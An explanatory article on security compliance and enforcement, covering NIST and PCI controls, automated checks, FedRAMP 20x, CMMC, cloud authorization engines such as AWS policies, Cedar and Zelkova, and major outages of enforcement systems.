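A cybersecurity framework is a list of controls that an organisation should have to protect its computers and data. The largest in common use is NIST SP 800-53, which has more than 1,000 controls, counting optional additions. It covers technical matters such as passwords and backups, as well as background checks on staff and locks on doors. US government agencies select a subset for each system based on how much harm a breach could do, and companies that sell them cloud services must meet many of the same controls.

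The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is narrower. A council set up by Visa, Mastercard and other card companies wrote it for every business that stores, processes or transmits card data. It has 12 main requirements, each divided into many detailed ones. No US federal law requires businesses to follow the standard. A shop follows it because its bank may otherwise stop handling its card payments, and because the card companies may fine it after a breach.

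### Following one requirement from text to finding

SC-28 in SP 800-53 is a control for protecting information "at rest", meaning data in storage. Each organisation fills in blanks in the control's text, including which information it will protect.

Suppose a company keeps customer records in 40 cloud databases. It fills in the blank with "all customer records" and decides to protect them with encryption, which scrambles the data so nobody can read it without a key. An engineer writes a program that runs every night. It gets a list of the company's databases from the cloud provider, reads each one's encryption setting, and marks the control as passed only if encryption is on for all of them. One night it finds two databases with encryption off.

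| Stage | In the example | Usual format |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Protect information at rest | A document for people to read |
| Machine-readable control | SC-28, with "all customer records" filled in | OSCAL |
| Automated test | Is encryption on for every database? | A short program, or SCAP for settings on single computers |
| Evidence record | Time, version of the test, name and setting of each database | A log file, which an OSCAL file can refer to |
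| Finding | Not satisfied: 2 of 40 databases unencrypted | OSCAL |

The security team moves the contents of the two databases into encrypted ones, and the test passes the following night. When the auditor arrives months later, she can read the record of the failure and the repair. She should also ask how the test works and how the company knows it has only 40 databases.

The engineer had to make the same kind of choices as the programmer of the bank's deposit filter. "All customer records" might include backups, developers' test copies, and spreadsheets that staff have downloaded, but the program checks only databases.

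SCAP, the Security Content Automation Protocol, is a set of formats from NIST for checking the settings of individual computers. A SCAP checklist has two main parts. The first, in a format called XCCDF, lists the rules, such as a minimum password length of 12 characters. The second, in a format called OVAL, specifies where on the computer to find each setting and which values pass. Different companies' scanners can read the same files, so a government agency can publish one checklist and compare the results from different scanners. XCCDF also has separate results for "fail", "error" and "not checked". A dashboard that turns red only for "fail" would show an unchecked computer as green.

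OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language, is a newer NIST format that covers the paperwork around the tests. It has separate file types for the catalogue of controls, the controls a system needs, how the system meets them, the assessor's results and the faults still to be fixed. All of them use the same identifier for a control, so a program can trace a failed database test back to SC-28 without anyone copying text between spreadsheets. A valid OSCAL file can still contain false statements, because the format only specifies where each answer goes.

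### A passed test without the control

The 40 databases could all pass while the company keeps another ten in a cloud account that the program can't read. The result would be correct for the databases tested, but a fifth of the company's databases might be unencrypted. This is a coverage problem, like TD Bank's unmonitored payments. A test can also be too weak to detect a fault, or detect one and still pass the system.

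Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, found both of these faults in the scanning services that certify online shops. A shop that takes cards must fill in a questionnaire about its own security and pass a quarterly external scan. Only businesses with more than a million card transactions a year may also need an on-site audit, so most shops are certified on the questionnaire and scan alone.

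In 2019 the researchers built a fake shop with 35 planted flaws. An outside scanner could in principle detect 29 of them, and the card council's rules required shops to fix 26 of those. The researchers had six scanning services examine the shop, four of them on the council's approved list. After each service's first scan, they fixed only the flaws it told them to fix, then ordered another scan to get the shop certified.

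| Scanning service | Approved by the council | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left in the certified shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 (shared technology) | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 6 | No | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | No | 7 | 25 |

All six services certified a shop that sent sensitive information, such as login details, over an unencrypted connection. They all detected that the shop's database was open to the internet, which should have meant automatic failure, but only two demanded a fix. The strictest service also mistook the shop's currency menu for a serious flaw, so the researchers had to change harmless code to get their certificate.

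The other six flaws were in how the shop stored data, and included saving full card numbers without encryption. No scan from outside can detect this, so a small shop's bank has only the shop's word that the encryption requirement is met. By the researchers' count, a scanner could verify the answers to 31 of the 340 questions in the longest version of the questionnaire.

The researchers then ran 17 gentler tests on 1,203 real shops and found that 86 percent had at least one flaw for which they should have lost their certificate. The most common, at 63 percent of shops, was loading program code from other websites without checking that nobody had altered it. Another 14 percent allowed sensitive information to travel unencrypted. Rahaman and colleagues assumed that these shops had passed their scans, which is likely, but they didn't confirm it, so the 86 percent is not an error rate for scanners.

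Six services are too few to represent the whole industry, but there is reason to expect leniency elsewhere, because shops choose and pay the services that certify them, and a strict service may lose customers to a lenient one. The council told the researchers that it tests approved services on flawed sites of its own, changes those tests so that nobody can memorize them, and warns or removes services after complaints.

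A company can use the researchers' method on its own dashboard at little cost, by creating an unencrypted database of invented records. If the dashboard is still green the next morning, the check has failed, whether because the test is weak, the program has crashed or the program isn't reading that account.

### A control without security

Suppose the company finds the ten missing databases and encrypts their disks. The control is in place, but disk encryption mainly protects against someone who steals the disk. The database decrypts the records for anyone who logs in, so a criminal with an employee's password can read them all. The current version of PCI DSS therefore doesn't accept disk encryption alone as protection for card numbers on fixed disks. The key also has to be kept safe. In one of the planted flaws, the fake shop encrypted its card numbers but left the key in its program's code,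 where an intruder could find it.

Some of these gaps are in the standards themselves. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) looked for security problems that an organisation would still have if it followed a standard exactly. Six researchers divided up three US standards, on tax data, payment cards and the electricity grid, and read them line by line. They recorded 148 problems, 81 of them in the tax standard, 46 in the card standard and 21 in the grid standard.

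Four experts who worked with the standards judged 49 of the problems, including nearly all of the most serious ones. They confirmed 36, meaning they had seen the problem or its effects in practice. They considered another 10 plausible and rejected three.

An organisation could follow the tax standard exactly and still restore its files after a break-in without checking whether the intruder had tampered with the backup. The card standard set no deadline for fixing flaws that a test attack had uncovered. The tax standard also made security worse by requiring staff to change their passwords regularly, which encourages people to write them down near their desks.

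The 73 percent confirmation rate probably doesn't apply to all 148 problems, because the researchers chose serious ones for review. The rate also differed greatly between standards. The card expert confirmed 18 of 20 problems, while the grid expert confirmed one of nine and called seven plausible, partly because other grid standards fill some of the gaps. The study examined the wording of rules, so it can't show how often these gaps lead to a breach. The two experts on the tax standard, who worked for New York City, said the city had extra defences that dealt with many of the problems. But the standard didn't require them, so an auditor using it as a checklist would give the same mark to an organisation without them. All four experts had seen auditors use standards as checklists.

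The researchers also criticised the card standard for covering only the part of a company's network that holds card data, since an attacker can break in elsewhere and then move into that part. They were told that version 4, then in development, would cover the whole network. But the published version still covers only the systems that handle card data and those that connect to them or could affect their security.

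### Checking every night instead of once a year

The simplest argument for continuous checks is that settings change between audits. If someone turns off a database's encryption on a random day, a yearly audit will find the change after an average of six months, and a nightly test will find it after an average of about 12 hours.

Software can also check everything, while auditors usually take samples. If two of the company's 40 databases are unencrypted and an auditor picks five at random, the chance that she misses both is

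(35 × 34) ÷ (40 × 39) = 76 percent.

Stevens and colleagues criticized the card standard for letting assessors look for wrongly stored card data on only a sample of systems. Card numbers have a known format, so software could search every system.

Yearly inspections also encourage companies to put off repairs. An assessor told the researchers that companies often delay them and then assign one or two people full-time for the last 30 to 40 days before an inspection. New York's staff spent about four months preparing for a tax-data audit, and electricity companies often spend a year preparing for their audits. The US retailer Target received its card-security certificate in September 2013, two months before a breach that exposed 40 million cards. This case is weak evidence for checking more often, because that helps only if controls lapse between audits. Target's controls might have lapsed,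 but the auditors might also have missed a fault, or the standard might have been inadequate.

Online shops already had quarterly scans in 2019, but repeating a scan doesn't help it find flaws it can't detect. More testing also uncovers more violations, which a company may prefer not to know about. The grid expert complained that the regulator fined electricity companies even for faults they reported themselves. He thought this encouraged the companies to do the minimum, and recommended ending such fines. A regulator that wants continuous checks would probably have to consider something similar.

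### FedRAMP 20x

FedRAMP 20x is the largest public attempt to replace written descriptions with automated checks. FedRAMP is the US government programme that vets cloud services before federal agencies use them. Under its older process, a provider described in prose how it met each of several hundred controls. Under 20x, which began in March 2025, providers submit measurements against a shorter list of Key Security Indicators. AWS's *Deep dive into FedRAMP 20x Key Security Indicators* counts 63 of them under 12 themes. Each indicator stands for one or more of the controls in SP 800-53.

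A provider that used to write "we encrypt customer data" would instead supply the output of a program like the nightly database test. An independent assessor checks the provider's approach, and FedRAMP reviews the result. The second phase of the pilot added what FedRAMP (2025) calls persistent validation, which requires the tests to keep running after the provider is certified.

The first pilot attracted more companies than FedRAMP could handle. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports that 26 providers submitted complete packages between 30 May and 18 August 2025. According to a FedRAMP blog post (2025), this was more services than its former approval board had processed in the board's last four years. But FedRAMP finished reviewing only 13 packages in the pilot. Automation had evidently made the evidence easier to prepare, but people still had to judge whether the tests were any good.

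MeriTalk's *Perplexity Earns First Full FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification* reports that FedRAMP published the final rules in June 2026 and opened the process to general applications in August. By early November, 26 companies had limited certificates from the pilots and nearly 100 products were in the queue. FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* reports seven full certificates at Class A, the new entry level. The AI company Perplexity had the first full certificate at Class C, the level for services that a whole agency might use.

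These results show that cloud companies can automate much of their evidence collection. FedRAMP also says in its account of the second phase that the tests fit into tools the providers already had, and that the approach adapts easily to higher security levels. Nobody can yet say whether services certified this way have fewer breaches than others, since most certificates are less than a year and a half old. FedRAMP also lacks good data on how widely agencies use these services.

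The provider also supplies the measurements that FedRAMP uses to judge it. An assessor who only confirms that the tests pass would repeat the mistake of trusting a green dashboard. She would learn more by asking the provider to turn off encryption on a dummy database and checking whether this triggers an alarm.

### The Pentagon's suspended assessments

On 13 July the US defence department suspended a rule that would have required many contractors to have a certificate from an independent assessor from 10 November 2026. The rule is part of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which applies to contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information, such as engineering drawings.

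The Department of War's official announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), blames "prohibitive compliance costs" and bureaucracy for driving innovative companies out of defence work. Contractors must still protect the information and assess themselves against a NIST standard, and the government will also carry out some assessments. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that on 18 November, while the pause was still in force, the head of a five-person company told a congressional hearing about a quote of just under $200,000, or nearly $40,000 per employee. The quote covered preparation and repairs as well as the assessor's fee.

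The department objects to the cost, and SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also wants the scheme to rely less on assessments at a single point in time. More than half of those who answered the department's request for comments supported the pause. By late October, a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

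The Cyber AB, the body that accredits CMMC assessors, objects that the defence industry has already tried self-assessment and that it didn't work. The Cyber AB has an obvious interest in outside assessments, but a recent case gives its argument some support. On 3 November 2026 two defence and aerospace contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed to pay $13 million to settle claims by the Department of Justice. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) describes allegations that the companies had submitted inaccurate assessments, lacked required security plans for long periods and had not fully implemented required controls. The alleged conduct lasted from January 2018 to October 2024. The case concerned the gap between the companies' records and their systems, since the government didn't point to any particular breach.

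Automated evidence could be cheaper than an outside assessor and more reliable than a questionnaire, at least for contractors that keep their data in the cloud. A nightly test should find a missing control in far less than six years. But it would cover only part of what these companies have to protect. Witnesses at the November hearing proposed shared online workspaces so that small suppliers would not have to build their own secure systems, but one witness pointed out that machine shops would still need printed drawings on the shop floor.

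## Deciding each cloud request against a written policy

A nightly test can leave an unencrypted database unnoticed for most of a day. Cloud providers also check each request before carrying it out. When a person or program asks to read a file, start a machine or change a setting, a policy engine compares the request with the customer's written policies and allows or denies it. Amazon's engine makes more than a billion of these decisions a second for over 200 services, according to the 2025 paper *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues).

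Amazon's engineers have proved mathematically that this engine follows its specification. Such a proof can't show that a customer's policies match what their author intended, and mistaken policies still expose data.

### How Amazon decides one request

Suppose an employee called Carlos wants to save a file in a storage bucket. According to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, AWS first confirms his identity and then gathers the facts of the request: who is making it, the action, the resource, and the context, such as the time and his network address.

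The engine then checks every policy that applies. According to AWS (2025), it denies requests by default and allows one only if a policy grants the access. A single policy that explicitly denies the request overrides any number of policies that allow it:

allowed = (at least one "allow" matches) and (no "deny" matches)

The order of the policies makes no difference, so a security team can ban something across the company without first reading every other team's policies. If somebody forgets to write a policy, the usual result is a refused request rather than a leak. The main exception is the account's root user, who has full access by default.

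Large companies add more layers of policy, such as a company-wide limit on what any account may do. A request must fall within that limit and also match an "allow" in a lower-level policy.

### A denial nobody intended

Suppose three policies apply to Carlos, adapted from an example in AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account*. One lets him list the company's buckets. Another gives him full access to his own bucket, called "carlos". The third keeps him out of the buckets that hold the company's activity logs, by denying him anything whose name matches "\*log\*". He tries to save two files:

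| Policy | Save carlos/report.csv | Save carlos/catalog.csv |
|---|---|---|
| Allow listing of buckets | No match | No match |
| Allow everything in "carlos" | Match | Match |
| Deny everything matching "\*log\*" | No match | Match |
| Decision | Allow | Deny |

The second result would surprise whoever wrote the policies. The asterisks stand for any characters, and a file's full name includes both the bucket name and the file name, so the pattern matches the "log" in "catalog". Giving Carlos another "allow" would not help, because the "deny" would override it too.

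The third policy isn't needed yet, since nothing allows Carlos into the log buckets. Companies write such bans in case a later policy grants too much access. The precaution is worthwhile, but here it has a drawback that its author didn't foresee.

Carlos will probably complain the same day, and someone will correct the pattern. If the pattern in an "allow" policy were too broad, strangers could read the company's files and nobody would have a reason to complain. People therefore tend to notice mistakes that block access much sooner than mistakes that grant it.

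### Rego, Cedar and checks on new deployments

Many companies treat such policies as code, writing the rules in a machine-readable language and then testing, versioning and deploying them like software. To correct the "\*log\*" pattern, an engineer would edit a text file, a colleague would review the change, and an automated test would confirm that Carlos can save catalog.csv and still can't open the logs.

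Amazon's policy language works only for Amazon's services. Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a free policy engine that works with almost any system and has its own policy language, Rego.

One common use is with Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines. Each program comes packaged in a "container". A developer submits a description of the containers she wants to run, and Kubernetes checks her identity and permissions. It can then send the description to OPA before it starts anything. This Rego rule objects to any container that asks for "privileged" status, which means nearly full control of the machine it runs on:

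```
deny contains "privileged container" if {
    some c in input.request.object.spec.containers
    c.securityContext.privileged == true
}
```

The rule checks each container in the request and adds an objection if one is privileged. Kubernetes rejects the request if there are any objections. But Kubernetes keeps containers that run briefly at start-up in a separate list, which this rule doesn't read, so a privileged container there would get through.

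This rule also allows any request it doesn't explicitly deny, the opposite of Amazon's default. Rego lets the policy writer choose the default, while Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon, always denies by default. Each Cedar policy begins with "permit" or "forbid", and the engine allows a request only if at least one "permit" policy matches it and no "forbid" policy does.

Cedar is deliberately less flexible than Rego. A Rego policy can fetch data over the network while it runs, which makes it hard to predict all its possible decisions. In *Cedar* (Wells, 2024), Amazon reports that its language performs far better than Rego and is at least as readable, though it calls the readability judgement subjective. Amazon designed Cedar and ran the comparison, so an outside test would be more convincing.

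If a Cedar policy causes an error, for instance by misspelling a property name, the engine ignores that policy, which its author may not expect. The engine may then wrongly refuse a request if the policy was a "permit", or let a forbidden request through if it was a "forbid". Cedar comes with a validator that finds such errors in advance, so skipping it is risky.

CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, accepted Cedar as an entry-level project in October 2025. AWS lists Cloudflare, MongoDB and one of its own services for controlling AI agents among Cedar's users.

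### Block, report or repair

A company that has written a rule can have the software block violations, only report them, or repair them automatically.

| Mode | Best suited to | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Clear rules where the harm is hard to undo, such as publishing customer data | Stops legitimate work |
| Report only | New or doubtful rules, and systems that are already running | Nobody acts on the reports |
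| Repair | Faults with a simple fix that rarely breaks anything, such as a missing label | Breaks something that relied on the old setting |

Suppose a company runs 400 programs on Kubernetes and wants to ban privileged containers. It starts in report-only mode and finds 30 programs that break the rule. In 24 of them a developer had copied the setting from an old file, but the other six are monitoring tools that need it. The company fixes the 24, exempts the six and then turns on blocking. If it had begun by blocking, the next update to any of the 30 would have failed, possibly during an urgent repair.

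The block applies only to new and changed deployments, so the company still needs reports on what is already running. S3's block on new public policies has the same limit.

Another way to catch a new policy's unexpected effects early is to run old requests through it and list those whose outcome changes. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) recommends this for a system that applies deny-first rules to AI agents. If Carlos had saved a catalogue in the past month, that request would have appeared in the list and revealed the fault in the "\*log\*" pattern.

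Automatic repair needs no human effort, but it can do damage. A program that closes every public storage bucket will also take down a public website that runs from one. It may also conflict with the company's deployment software, which restores the old setting from a file each time it runs. If the repair happens after the setting takes effect, the data is exposed in the meantime. Some systems avoid this by correcting the request before they carry it out, for instance by adding encryption to a new database whose creator forgot it. But the creator may never learn of the mistake and may repeat it somewhere without automatic repair.

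### Checking every possible request

Tests and past requests cover only cases that somebody thought of or that have already happened. A question such as "Can anyone outside the company read this data?" concerns every possible request, far too many to try one by one. Amazon answers such questions with Zelkova, a tool that turns a policy into a logical formula.

*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, uses a university course as an example. Students should be able to read the exam, and teaching assistants both the exam and the answers. The policy allows everyone to read every file in the course folder but denies students the answers.

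The lecturer might test this with four requests, one from a student and one from an assistant for each file. All four would give the right result. Yet the policy has made the whole folder public. For a person *p* and a file *r*, it amounts to

allowed(*p*, *r*) = (*r* is in the folder) and not (*p* is a student and *r* is the answers).

To check for outsiders, Zelkova adds the condition that *p* is neither a student nor an assistant. It then passes the combined formula to a solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. Here the solver would quickly find a match, because any outsider can read any file. A student who requests the answers without logging in may get them too.

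If the solver proves that no such values exist, the result covers every possible request, including ones involving people or files that don't exist yet. The same method can compare two versions of a policy by searching for a request that one allows and the other denies.

In the worst case, such questions are extremely hard for a computer to answer, but real policies are mostly simple. Backes and colleagues found that Zelkova answered 99 percent of questions in under 160 milliseconds. Amazon now uses it a billion times a day, according to Torlak's *SymCert* (2026). Zelkova can raise false alarms because its formulas may occasionally include access that the real engine would refuse, but they are designed to include all access that the engine would allow.

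S3 uses Zelkova to block public access to buckets. If the solvers run out of time, S3 treats the bucket as public and blocks outsiders. This protects the data, but it could cut off people who should have access, even though the customer changed nothing. When Amazon tested a newer solver, it timed out on some questions that the old one could answer, so Amazon runs several solvers at once and takes the first answer.

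Someone also has to define "outside the company" or "public" before the solver can start. A policy that admits most of the internet is public, but one that admits only a few office network addresses is not. *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) explains that Zelkova counts the addresses a policy admits and treats the policy as public if the number exceeds a threshold. The proof is exact, but it relies on a threshold that people choose.

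### Several policies at once

Zelkova originally analysed one policy at a time, which can give the wrong answer when several apply. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program called Ace that tries to read photos in a bucket belonging to a different account. The bucket's policy grants access to Ace's account as a whole and doesn't mention Ace. A policy in Ace's own account lets Ace read the bucket. Together the two policies allow the request, because Ace's account has passed its permission on to Ace, but the bucket's policy appears to refuse Ace when analysed alone.

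Barnett and colleagues built a tool that follows permissions as one account passes them to another. It agreed with Amazon's real engine on all of the about 1,500 combinations of policies they tested. A third program, which followed Amazon's public documentation, got two unusual cases wrong, and Amazon has since corrected the documentation. Customers who relied on the old text could have written a policy that did something they didn't expect, even though the engine worked correctly.

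Amazon uses the tool about two million times a week. One use is to check a proposed change to a company-wide policy before it takes effect. The tool looks for access that the change would wrongly grant, and for access that staff and programs need but would lose.

In June 2025 Amazon released a similar tool for Cedar. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a photo-sharing app whose single policy lets people see their own photos and anyone's public ones. To make the policy easier to read, a developer splits it into three. The first permits owners to see their photos, the second permits everyone to see image files, and the third forbids access to private photos. The tool reports that the new version allows less than the old one. The third policy overrides the first, so people can no longer see their own private photos. The developer fixes this by moving the exception for private photos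 into the second policy, and the tool then proves that the revised policies are equivalent to the original.

### How Amazon proved and tested Cedar

An analysis of policies is only useful if the engine behaves as the analysis assumes. To check this, Cedar's developers wrote a short model of the engine in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical proof. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes proofs that a matching "forbid" always causes a denial, that the order of policies never matters, and that the software always finishes.

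The proofs apply to the model, which has about 1,700 lines of code. The version that customers run has nearly 16,000 lines in another language, Rust, because it needs to be fast and produce helpful error messages. The developers test this version instead of proving it correct. Every day they generate millions of random policies and requests, run them through both versions and look for differences in the results. They also test some parts of the production code directly, such as the part that reads a policy's text.

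| Method | Bugs found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the model | 4 | The validator could run forever |
| Random comparison of the two versions | 10 | They disagreed about which network addresses were valid |
| Random tests of specific properties | 11 | The formatter deleted comments |

In the network address bug, the production code accepted addresses written with octal numbers, which use only the digits 0 to 7, and the model did not. The difference could matter because some programs read "010" as ten and others as eight, so a policy meant to trust one network might admit another. In a different case, the error was in the model rather than the production code.

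Random testing also missed at least nine bugs. It missed one in the operation that checks whether someone belongs to a group, which many policies depend on, because the tests never produced the inputs that triggered it. It also missed the flaw that could make the validator run forever, which only the proofs caught. Generating useful inputs is difficult because a random policy usually refers to things that don't exist, and so tests little except the error messages. Even after the developers improved their method, about a third of the conditions it produced were just "true" or "false".

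Torlak has since extended the proofs to the tools that analyse Cedar policies. She wrote and proved five kinds of analysis in one working day, after about 500 hours of work on the proofs they rely on. The proofs still don't cover the solver, so a bug in it could produce a wrong answer.

### Replacing an engine in use

Amazon had a harder task with its main authorization engine, which was already about a decade old and in constant use. Every change risked breaking something for a customer, and by 2019 the engineers no longer thought ordinary testing and review gave them enough assurance. They spent four years building a replacement meant to behave exactly the same way.

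They first used the old engine's code and documentation to write a formal specification of what it did. They proved 52 statements about the specification, including that a "deny" always overrides an "allow". Then they wrote a faster version of the engine in Dafny, a programming language designed for proofs, proved that it matched the specification, and automatically translated it into Java, the old engine's language.

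Throughout 2023 the new engine ran alongside the old one on real requests, without affecting any decision. Chakarov and colleagues report starting with 0.1 percent of requests and gradually increasing this to all of them. The comparison revealed seven differences. In each case the proof was sound, but the specification didn't describe the old engine accurately.

One difference came from a decision to ignore milliseconds. Suppose a policy allows access up to and including 0.5 seconds after noon, and a request arrives 0.7 seconds after noon. The old engine would deny the request, but an engine that ignores milliseconds would treat both times as exactly noon and allow it.

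The final version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests. Amazon switched to it in early 2024, ran the old engine in the background for another month, and found no further differences. The new engine makes decisions about three times as fast.

The proofs also took work to maintain. At one stage, most changes to the code or its tools broke at least one proof, even when the change had nothing to do with that proof, and repairs delayed releases by up to 14 days. The engineers rewrote the most fragile proofs and reduced the number that broke easily from 41 to 4.

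This is unusually strong evidence that an automated check works as specified, but it depended on having an old engine whose decisions could be treated as correct. A company that automates a new rule has nothing similar to compare it with. Agreement with the old engine also could not show whether the old decisions were what customers wanted.

### When the policy itself is wrong

A perfect engine would still have refused Carlos's catalogue and published the exam answers, because the mistakes were in the policies. Even specialists make such mistakes. Torlak ran a demonstration tool on eight sample applications published by Cedar's own developers and found likely authoring mistakes in three. Some policies had no effect because another policy already covered the same requests. Those redundant policies were harmless, but they suggest that the author misunderstood the policies' combined effect.

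The 2019 breach at the US bank Capital One was far more serious. An intruder used a misconfigured firewall to obtain the credentials of an internal role that could list and read the bank's storage buckets. She copied data on about 106 million people in the US and Canada, and a regulator later fined the bank $80 million. Amazon's engine allowed her requests because the bank's policies gave that role access.

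A solver might not have raised an alarm either. Under the policies, only an internal role could read the data, so a check for access from outside the bank would have found none. It would have been more useful to ask whether a firewall needed to read customer files at all, but the policies contained no information about that.

Figures on how often this happens are rough. In IBM's 2023 survey of about 550 breached organisations, attackers got in through wrong cloud settings in 11 percent of cases, less often than through phishing or stolen passwords. The figure may understate the problem, because a stolen password does more harm if its owner had more access than necessary. Cloud providers had by then offered automated checks on settings for years, but the survey can't show how many breaches those checks prevented, or whether the affected organisations had switched them on.

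Amazon found that most customers would not write down in advance who should have access, so its Access Analyzer instead lists everyone outside an account who can reach the data inside it. Someone at the customer's company then marks each entry as intended or not. This takes much less effort than writing a specification, and it can expose a mistake that nobody thought to test for. But the reviewer has to know why each outsider has access, and in a large company the person who knew may have left.

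## When the enforcement system itself fails

A policy engine that has been proven to decide correctly can still go down. If every request has to pass its check, an outage may stop the whole service, even when nothing else is wrong. Engineers call such a component a single point of failure. Wider coverage makes the problem worse because more of the company's work depends on the check.

Suppose an online service works 99.99 percent of the time, which leaves about 53 minutes of downtime a year. The company adds a check that is equally reliable but fails at different times. Requests now succeed only when both are working, so downtime doubles to about 105 minutes. Most companies would accept that if the failures were short and scattered. But between July 2024 and November 2025, three very large systems each failed almost everywhere at once after a routine update to the data the system used to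 make decisions.

Companies usually test new code at length and release it gradually, but they often treat rules as data and send them to every machine within seconds or minutes. Speed matters because a rule against a new kind of attack is most useful in its first hours. However, a program has to read each rule, and an unusual rule can make it run code that has never run before.

### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

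Google uses a program called Service Control to help check that each request to its cloud services is authorised and within the customer's quota, the maximum amount of a service that the customer may use. Each region has its own copy of the program and its own policy database, but Google copies policy changes between the databases almost instantly. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), by Google's customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's incident report on how this arrangement failed.

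On 29 May 2025, Google added code for a new kind of quota check. It released the code region by region and saw no problems, because the code would run only after someone added a policy that used it. The code had no error handling for missing values. It also had no feature flag, a setting that keeps new code off until engineers enable it for one group of users at a time. Google believes a flag would have exposed the fault before it reached customers.

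At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields went into the database, and within seconds every region had a copy. Service Control crashed when it tried to use a missing value. Each time it restarted, it read the same policy and crashed again.

Engineers started work within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. The new code had a "red button" for turning it off, which they had applied everywhere after about 40 minutes. Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, one of the larger ones, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they read from. Engineers had to slow the restarts, and full recovery there took up to 2 hours 40 minutes. TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025) reproduces Google's preliminary notice, which gives three hours for the whole incident.

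The page where Google reports outages was also down, so Google didn't post its first public notice until about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers got no warning from their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud. GitLab hosts software projects, and its *Incident Review* (2025) records 2 hours 56 minutes of disruption.

### CrowdStrike and Cloudflare

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a security program that runs deep inside Windows and looks for signs of an attack. CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor's code first to its own computers and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind, but it sent rule updates to everyone at once. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) still describes these updates as "configuration data; it is not code".

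In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a sensor that could apply a new type of rule. The definition of this type listed 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values. The first rules accepted anything in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to read a value there, and four releases of such rules worked. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a particular value in that field. CrowdStrike's checking program, the Content Validator, approved the rule because it relied on the definition with 21 fields. The sensor then tried to read a 21st value, past the end of its list, and crashed Windows.

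CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices* (Doan and Day, 2024) cites Microsoft's estimate that 8.5 million devices were affected. Withdrawing the update did not repair them. A computer that kept crashing might not stay on long enough to download the corrected file, so someone had to delete the faulty one by hand. About 99 percent of sensors were back online ten days later.

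Cloudflare relays traffic for many websites and filters out attacks. One of its filters scores how likely each request is to come from a bot, using a file that lists the traits to consider. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled this file with duplicates (Cloudflare, 2025). The file normally listed about 60 traits, but the duplicates pushed it past the 200 that the software reading it could accept, and the software crashed.

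Cloudflare generated the file every five minutes, and at first only some of the new files were bad, so its network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, which delayed the diagnosis.

| | Google Cloud | CrowdStrike | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 12 June 2025 | 19 July 2024 | 18 November 2025 |
| The update | Quota policy with blank fields | Rule that used a 21st field | File with more than 200 traits |
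| The program's fault | Could not handle a missing value | Supplied only 20 values | Crashed when the file exceeded its limit |
| Reach | All regions | 8.5 million Windows devices | Most of the company's core traffic |
| Duration | Up to about 3 hours | 78 minutes until withdrawal; 10 days until 99 percent of sensors were back | About 3 hours for most traffic; nearly 6 in all |

None of these failures was an attack. Each began when unexpected data reached faulty code that was already in place and had caused no trouble until then. The data went everywhere before anyone could see its effect. Cloudflare later blamed the November outage, and another in December, on code that assumed its input would always be valid. The code in the other two failures made the same assumption.

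The closest parallel in 2026 was the failure of a safety filter for AI models. Google Cloud (2026) reports that on 27 February a configuration change disrupted the filter for Google's Gemini models. Certain requests triggered the fault, the filter lost capacity, and customers got error messages for 1 hour 58 minutes, until Google had reversed the change. This failure was smaller, mostly affecting US regions, and it raised error rates without stopping the service completely. But all the Gemini models offered through the affected service depended on the same filter, so switching to another Gemini model would not have helped.

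### Fail open or fail closed

A company has to decide in advance what happens to requests when the check returns no result. The system can either let them all through, which is called failing open, or stop them all, which is called failing closed.

Suppose a policy engine works 99.99 percent of the time and receives a million requests a minute, of which one in 10,000 should be denied. During its 53 minutes of downtime a year, about 53 million requests arrive. Allowing them all (failing open) lets through about 5,300 violations, while denying them all (failing closed) blocks about 53 million legitimate requests.

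Failing closed therefore stops 9,999 legitimate requests for every violation it prevents. It costs less overall only if

harm from one violation > 9,999 × cost of one wrongly stopped request.

If each stopped request costs the company one cent in lost business, the dividing line between failing open and failing closed is about $100 of harm per violation. A customer who exceeds a quota for an hour does less harm than that, and the company can bill for the excess later, so a quota check should usually fail open. A check on who may read medical records should fail closed, because nobody can undo a leak. A broker's order limits should also fail closed, because a faulty trading program can lose far more in a few minutes than the broker would earn from the missed trades.

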